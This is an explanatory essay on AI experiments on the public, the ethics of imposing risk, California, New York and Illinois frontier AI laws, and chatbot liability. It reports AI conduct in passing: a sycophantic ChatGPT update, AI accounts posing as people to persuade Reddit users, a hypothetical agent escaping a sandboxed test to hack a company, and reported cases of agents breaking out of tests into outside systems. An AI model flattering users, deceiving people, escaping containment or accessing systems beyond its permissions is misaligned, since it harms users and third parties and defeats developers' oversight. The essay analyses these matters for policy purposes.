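Koko, a mental health start-up, runs an online service where people in distress receive short supportive messages from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the company had used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to help about 4,000 people. GPT-3 drafted replies, which human helpers could send or edit. Recipients rated these messages higher than those that people wrote alone. But Morris wrote that once recipients learned a machine had helped, the support "didn't work", because "simulated empathy feels weird". Koko withdrew the feature.

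Advertising Law Updates' *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use* reports that Morris believed the test was exempt from consent requirements, and that AI ethicists objected to using a language model in so sensitive a setting with no apparent consent. Morris may well have been right about the law, since no federal rule required Koko to ask for consent if it used no federal money and tested no medical device. The criticism did some damage to Koko's reputation, but no outside body was responsible for examining what happened. The results are also hard to learn from, because Morris shared them in a series of tweets and a high rating for one message does not show whether the recipient felt better a week later.

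University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive AI comments were on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Posters award a mark to commenters who succeed, and the researchers used these marks to measure persuasion. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they used AI accounts posing as people to post more than 1,700 comments. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the argument could be tailored to them. The invented characters included a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). In a draft paper, the researchers estimated that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human users.

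The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university. Its ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding and they did neither. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were small. After more protest, the researchers apologized and said they would not publish. Reddit threatened legal action and said it would do more to verify that users are human.

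The university's oversight failed to prevent the experiment, which counts against relying on ethics committees that can only advise. However, the moderators could complain to the university, which had a record of what the researchers had promised and the power to discipline them. If a company had run the same accounts to improve a persuasive chatbot, Reddit could still have sued it for breaking the site's rules, but the moderators would have had no committee to write to, and the company would have had no reason to tell them about the experiment.

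### Whether a release is itself an experiment

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Software companies have grown used to releasing unfinished products and watching what users do. Taylor argues that the public is the subject of an experiment that nobody has reviewed for possible harms, while much regulation makes individuals responsible for their own safety. On this view, students cheating with ChatGPT and lawyers citing cases it invented are early results of the experiment.

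*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. On April 25 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that staff responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but managers overruled them when A/B tests on users showed that they kept coming back. Return visits are weak evidence that a change is good for users, since a lonely person may return to a flattering chatbot every night.

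Meyer, who has long defended companies that experiment, argued with the psychologist Christopher Chabris that a company "experiments" on people without their consent whenever it introduces a product whose effects it doesn't know (quoted in Collins, *Please experiment on us*). A company that runs a proper comparison at least learns about those effects, yet people judge it more harshly. Meyer and her colleagues showed participants short stories in which a leader either imposed an untested policy on everyone or compared two such policies by assigning people to them at random. Many participants complained about the lack of consent to the comparison, but according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, fewer than 1% raised consent when the leader imposed a single policy.

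This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid A/B tests but allow untested releases, though it is a much weaker defense of the releases themselves. If an untested release is as much an experiment as a test is, both need some check when the possible harm is serious. Meyer also concedes that companies don't always test for the customer's benefit. A casino company once set some slot machines to keep 7% of the money and others to keep 5%. Gamblers couldn't tell the difference, so the company moved all its machines to 7%.

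Regulators and the public rarely see the results of the tests companies run on users, as Lawfare's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* points out. A law requiring developers to hand over the results of tests on mental health or dependence would target the riskiest tests without requiring consent for minor changes such as a new font. Companies might respond by testing less, as Meyer worries, so the duty would also have to cover untested releases.

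### People who never agreed to anything

Users have at least clicked to accept a company's terms, but its models can also harm people who haven't. A landlord might ask a chatbot whether to trust a tenant, an agent might break into someone's computer by mistake, or a model might help someone plan a deadly attack. OpenAI's terms forbid users to rely on output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, housing or jobs, but that person isn't a party to the contract and may never find out that someone broke it.

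Research ethics rules do little to protect bystanders. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on such research, concludes that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting people. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, a review board may count the benefits that new knowledge could bring to society but should not count the possible long-range harms of applying it. The committee thought the most important harms of AI research fall on groups rather than on individual participants. A study of a tool that later discriminates against a whole neighborhood could therefore pass review easily. Applying the Common Rule to every frontier developer would leave this gap open.

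### The ethics of imposing risk

If people needed permission from everyone they might hurt, one person's refusal could stop any activity that puts others at risk. Drivers sometimes hit strangers, and a person who lights a stove in an apartment building could burn it down. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that such a rule would bring society to a standstill. Treating a risk as harmless unless someone gets hurt is no better, since that would permit Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger as long as the gun didn't fire.

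Risk poses a hard problem for anyone who believes in strong individual rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a forbidden harm must be before imposing that risk stops violating the victim's rights, and found no natural place to draw the line. He considered letting people take risks if they compensate those they hurt. Compensation can make up for a broken window, but it can't repay someone who has died, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay the survivors. Nozick added that people would live in fear if others could do anything to them as long as they paid compensation.

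One alternative is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing rules for a society without knowing which person in it they will be, and concluded that they would want the highest average welfare. They would accept a small risk of disaster in return for large enough benefits, such as new medicines. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would first protect whoever ends up worst off, and so would be much more cautious. The result therefore depends heavily on which theorist's version is used. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more basic objection, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Showing that someone would have agreed may show that the terms are fair, but it doesn't mean the person agreed.

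In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon judges conduct by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. The result depends heavily on whether we consider people's objections before or after the harm occurs. If a release added a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of the world's 8 billion people, each would have only a very weak objection beforehand, because the added risk is about that of a 200-mile car journey. Afterwards, about 8,000 people would be dead, and each of them would have as strong an objection as anyone can have. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging such risks beforehand, because otherwise we could hardly justify giving children a vaccine that very rarely kills. His argument is strongest when the people at risk also benefit, as vaccinated children do.

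Fair exchange is a different way to justify risk. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the lawyer George Fletcher argued that drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, so none has a special grievance about ordinary driving. Someone who keeps a tiger imposes a risk that the neighbors don't impose in return, and should pay if it escapes. Hansson similarly proposes accepting a person's exposure to a risk if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

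A frontier developer looks more like the tiger's owner than like a driver. A farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI or its shareholders. The farmer may one day benefit from an AI-designed malaria drug, but nothing guarantees that they will be able to get it. On Hansson's test, a developer that intends to benefit humanity would still need to share the gains with the people who bear the risks, or at least make sure that they can collect compensation.

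A third justification is political authority. John Locke held in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who form a political community agree to be bound by its majority, and that even someone traveling on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume objected that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board when the alternative is to jump into the sea. His objection applies equally to the idea that people accept the risks of AI by continuing to live in a world that has it. Still, democracies decide on risks, for example by setting speed limits, without asking each person, and most people think this legitimate because everyone had a vote and can try to change the law.

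### What could stand in for each person's consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition to last until the work has both broad scientific agreement that it can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The statement is a few lines long and doesn't specify who counts as the public or how to measure public support.

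Polls are the easiest way to measure public support. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slowly". In a September Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous, so whether a developer finds support could depend on where it asks.

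A poll of this kind shows neither consent nor refusal, because respondents gave a quick opinion about speed or danger and had no proposal to accept or reject. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" may still want the technology. Developers don't have to act on the results. The people who answered also can't consent for those who didn't, any more than the 64% could take away the rights of the other 36%. A company can't treat its billion users as having voted for its next model either, because they only wanted help with tasks such as writing an email.

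Legislation comes closer to consent, because voters choose the legislators and can replace them. A legislature can also attach conditions to a risk and change them when the facts change. When California and New York passed laws that regulate frontier developers without forbidding their work, they gave that work something like democratic permission. That permission is weak where legislators saw only what the companies chose to tell them, and it doesn't extend to people in other countries, who bear many of the same risks but can't vote for those legislators.

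A referendum puts the decision to voters. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power plant, and it never ran. That vote worked because it concerned a single decision about a single plant. A vote on AI in general would be too vague to guide anyone, and a vote on a particular model would be out of date within months. The United States also has no way to hold a binding national referendum.

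Citizens' assemblies deal with complicated questions better than polls do because their members are much better informed. Organizers choose ordinary people at random, in proportions that match the population, and the members hear evidence and question experts over several weekends before making recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. Members recommended ending the ban, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters agreed. But nobody elects the members of an assembly, so their recommendations carry authority mainly when a parliament or the voters take them up, as happened in Ireland.

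Ethics review could cover individual projects if reviewers were allowed to consider harm to outsiders. Stanford University has tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, which SACHRP lists among useful models. Researchers applying for certain university grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and the university releases the money only after a panel finishes its review. The panel has influence because the university controls the grant. Frontier developers raise their own money, and a review board appointed by a company depends on it for members and budget. A legislature would have to give an outside panel some other power over the company, such as the power to delay a release.

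## What state laws make developers disclose

The three American state laws on frontier AI require developers to describe how they manage severe risks and to report certain accidents to the state. None of them lets an official hold back a model because it looks dangerous. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on January 1, 2027. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, all three share one template, which comes from California.

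### The "trust but verify" reasoning

SB 53 was a compromise. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had also written the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have clarified developers' liability. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed principles based on "trust but verify" and aimed to reduce serious risks while leaving room for innovation. SB 53's opening findings cite the report.

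The reasoning behind California's law starts from a problem that *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, calls an evidence dilemma. The technology changes so quickly that detailed safety rules written now may lock in methods that don't work, but people may get hurt while a legislature waits for better evidence. Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the companies. California therefore lets each company design its own safety practices, requires it to publish them, and gives the state some ways to check whether the published account is true. Legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes the law as a way to gather evidence without stalling a valuable technology.

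California's SB 53 lets a company set its own danger thresholds and choose its own safeguards. To check on companies, it bans false statements, requires reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries about internal use, protects employees who speak up, and imposes fines. This is less verification than the slogan "trust but verify" suggests. Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and the law gives that office no power to inspect a company or demand the evidence behind a published claim. The attorney general could obtain documents in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to sue.

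### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any later training that adapts the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

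A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

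Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
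- by evading the control of its developer or user

Risks from information that is easy to find elsewhere or from lawful federal government activity don't count. A framework can therefore comply without mentioning users who become dependent on a chatbot or applicants whom a model unfairly rejects.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in its system card, the document about a model's abilities and tests that leading developers already publish. Readers usually cannot check the tests behind these summaries.

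New York's wording is a little stricter. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. California asks only how the company "approaches" them, which leaves more room for generalities. New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contact people, and to share the cost of the office that enforces the law. That office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, opened a registration portal in November 2026, The Paypers reports.

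Illinois was the last state to adopt the template, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays both the frameworks and the audits until January 1, 2028. It also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a form that software can read, which should help researchers compare them.

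### What developers must report, and to whom

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
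- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. SB 53 does not define that word, so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies to settle on their own definition. New York allows 72 hours, starting either when the company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Under this wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or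 serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Large developers must also summarize for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the company follows another reasonable schedule. The company can set that schedule itself in California but needs the agreement of the state's office in New York.

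| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same; exempts academic research at New York colleges | Same as California |
| What they publish | Framework (large developers) and a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus audit findings; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
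| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff; they can sue and recover legal fees | No section on whistleblowers | Protects safety staff |
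| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| State's first incident summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and only large developers can be fined. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the states' annual summaries will give anonymous totals, so the public may learn how many incidents happened but not which companies had them.

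New York's legislators first passed a tougher law, but replaced it with the California model before it took effect. The original would have required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Employees who speak up

A state that cannot inspect a company depends heavily on people inside it to report problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also bans contracts that would prevent such reports. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists.

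Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any who are accused in the report.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and needs to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. Illinois copied the internal reporting channel and the ban on retaliation, but not these rules for lawsuits.

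The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product manager who overhears that the company has hidden a bad test result probably doesn't qualify, and neither do outside contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The title overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking. But an employee outside the safety team who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal has much less protection.

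### Would a break-in during a test count?

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking ability on a network cut off from the internet. The agent finds a gap, gets online and breaks into a software company's servers to look for answers to its test. It copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the software company spends $200,000 cleaning up.

The rule on stolen weights doesn't apply because the agent took other files and injured no one. The developer clearly lost control of its model, but the loss-of-control rule also requires death or bodily injury.

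The rule on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the break-in, because an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But the law is concerned with a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the $200,000 in harm is one five-thousandth of that sum. The rule also requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, so it would not be enough to argue that the break-in shows such a risk exists.

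The developer would have most trouble with the rule on deception. If the agent only used a gap in the network, the developer could say that the agent deceived nobody, but that argument would be much weaker if the agent had disguised its traffic or falsified its activity logs. The exception for tests might not help either, since it covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and this was a test of hacking. The rule would still require a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges that first, when it decides whether to file a report, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that the risk hasn't changed.

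The developer would therefore probably not have to file an incident report in any of the three states. The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois makes no difference, because it applies only to events that meet the definition. The 24-hour warning requirement also applies only to those events.

New York's abandoned version might have covered the break-in. The original text, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also counted the critical failure of technical controls. The developer could have disputed that the risk had increased, but it could not have argued that the break-in didn't count because no one was injured.

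Other duties might bring the break-in to light. If the company assesses what the episode implies about internal use, it sends the state a confidential summary, perhaps three months later. If the company promised in its own framework to report escapes, breaking that promise is a violation that can lead to a fine, but a developer can avoid this by leaving the promise out.

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but California concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's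 security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On September 18 Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to propose changes, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

### The first year of SB 53

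The law has produced few results that the public can count. The legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring publication changed little. But a company now has to keep its framework and explain any revisions, and it can be fined for breaking it. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law shortly before it took effect.

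In December 2026, nobody outside the government knew how many incidents developers had reported, because the reports are confidential and the first official summary was not due until the new year. Mondaq noted that early in 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime. The public learned of the year's best-known incidents from the companies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had escaped from tests and entered the systems of three outside organizations.

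The attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026, and one public dispute shows how difficult such a case could be. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the requirement as covering only models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can later defend themselves by pointing to ambiguous wording, and a court would have to decide what that wording meant.

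### How much companies disclose without being forced

The best measure of voluntary disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from just before SB 53 took effect. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities, risks and tests; and what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its policies. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information, with AI agents helping to search and people checking what the agents found. Companies could then respond to their scores.

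The index's average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in between. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Amazon's score fell 2 points from 2024, Anthropic's 5, Google's 6, OpenAI's 14, Meta's 29 and that of Mistral, a French developer, 37.

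The average score fell partly because the method changed. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Companies had also published new information in their 2024 submissions, which raised their scores that year. But some disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

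The index measures what companies disclose, so a company could score well while building a dangerous model. It still helps in judging SB 53 because it shows where disclosure is poorest. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They disclosed more about tests of abilities and risks, though often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the questions will look better than it is. SB 53 mostly requires summaries of risk assessments, a subject on which companies were already relatively open. It does not require them to publish their training compute or figures on use. California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, covers part of the gap.

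### Objections and replies

Some opponents think the laws require too much disclosure. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance costs. xAI also raised trade secret concerns in arguing against AB 2013.

The objection that disclosure would expose secrets is weak for SB 53, because a company may redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it redacted and why, and keep the full version for five years. The greater danger is that companies will redact too much. No California official routinely compares the two versions, whereas the auditor in Illinois will see both.

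Compliance costs are a stronger objection for a company that has just crossed the compute threshold than for OpenAI or Google. The revenue threshold exempts such a company from the framework and the quarterly summaries, and the company can use its system card as the transparency report. The three states' different deadlines and registration forms still create extra work. Companies will probably meet the strictest common standard everywhere. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks this could turn the three laws into a de facto national standard. The laws allow a developer to satisfy the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved one.

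Critics on the other side think the laws demand too little, because each company writes the framework by which the state will judge it, and a vague framework is hard to break. Fines may even encourage companies to promise less, since a company that commits to specific tests risks a penalty that a company with only general commitments does not.

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that required transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that the state laws hold developers to their safety commitments. The transparency index supports the case for a legal minimum, since companies became less open when disclosure was voluntary. But the laws can hold developers to their commitments only if those commitments are specific, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

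Singer and colleagues treat the amount of detail in frameworks as something California must still decide as it implements its law. New York requires detail, and it plans to have its enforcement office review companies' frameworks with a new research center at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in backing. An expert reviewer could at least tell a company when a paragraph is too vague, though it remains to be seen whether the office will penalize poor drafting.

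The Carnegie report concedes much of the critics' case on incidents. It says California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation of models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It still defends SB 53 as a first step. Some of its authors have a stake in the approach, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind the 2025 California report, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised the authors, has joined OpenAI.

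The evidence argument is a poor defense of the present incident definition, though it was persuasive in 2025, when nobody had much experience with dangerous agents. A law meant to collect early warnings did not require a developer to report that its agents had broken into another company. A lower threshold would produce more reports, some of them trivial, and the state would need staff to sort them. Since the reports are confidential, filing an unnecessary one would do a company little harm.

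The fines are also small for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. Fines can add up over several violations, and the embarrassment of a state lawsuit may matter more than the money, especially to a company with public shareholders. The laws don't let injured people sue a developer for breaking its framework, but they leave other legal claims intact. Someone suing a developer for negligence could therefore use its published promises as evidence of what it knew it should do.

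## Liability for harm to users and to their victims

The state frontier laws give injured people no right to sue, so people who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death have turned to tort law. FIRE, an American free speech group, cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. They range from a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung to a father who alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son toward suicide. Most were at an early stage in December 2026. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy, so the rulings so far show which claims can go forward but don't establish that any company did wrong.

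### What an injured person must prove

Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, or the family if the person has died, must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

American judges sometimes treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a million people a year ask a chatbot how to stop taking a prescription drug, that one in 100,000 of them would die from following a bad answer, and that a court values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is ten deaths,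 or $100 million a year. If a filter costing $5 million a year would prevent those deaths, a company that didn't install it would be careless. But the burden also includes what users lose when the filter blocks good answers. If it denied 200,000 people a year help worth $1,000 each, the burden would be $205 million and leaving the filter out would be reasonable.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer or seller must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces this rule to Roger Traynor, a California judge. He argued in 1944 that the public can't inspect mass-produced goods for dangers, and that a manufacturer can guard against those dangers and insure against the cost of injuries. His court adopted the rule in 1963.

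The injured person still has to prove a defect. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn people about a danger.

Plaintiffs must prove causation whether they sue for negligence or for a defective product. They must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the company's negligence or the product's defect, and that the link is close enough to make it fair to hold the company responsible. Judges have traditionally treated a suicide as the dead person's own act, which often broke that link, though they have made exceptions.

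The way language models work makes defects harder to identify. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses particular words. Plaintiffs therefore can't identify a faulty line of code, but they can point to choices the company made, such as rewarding agreeable answers in training or letting a conversation about suicide continue for hours.

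OpenAI's terms of use, which limit its liability to $100 or a year's payments, probably offer it little protection in these cases. American courts generally do not let a seller use a contract to escape liability when a defective product injures a consumer. A minor can usually cancel a contract, and a victim who never used ChatGPT did not accept the terms. The terms also send disputes to private arbitration, which could be a bigger obstacle for adult users because federal law favors arbitration.

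### Whether a chatbot is a product

According to National Law Review, OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". Product liability traditionally covers physical goods. Services fall under negligence law because a customer usually deals directly with the provider and can more easily show what went wrong. A chatbot has no physical form, but its developer supplies the same model to millions of people it never meets, which resembles the situation that worried Traynor.

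Courts have already split over whether social media platforms are products. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that platforms such as Instagram and TikTok are not products but allowed young users to sue for negligence. A federal judge hearing similar claims that year looked at each feature separately and found that some were enough like physical goods to count as products. In a case about teenagers who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product liability claims proceed.

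The leading chatbot ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go forward, treating the app as a product for the claims about its design features. The case later settled, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Conway's ruling was preliminary and came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

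A company can defeat a product liability claim and still be found negligent. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young user, known in court as K.G.M., although the court had removed her product claims before trial. The jury's award and one by a New Mexico jury the same month totaled $381 million, according to TNW (2026). Without product liability, chatbot plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness, and to do that they need the company's internal records.

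### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a stranger posts a dangerous diet on Facebook and a reader falls ill, the reader can sue the stranger but generally not Facebook.

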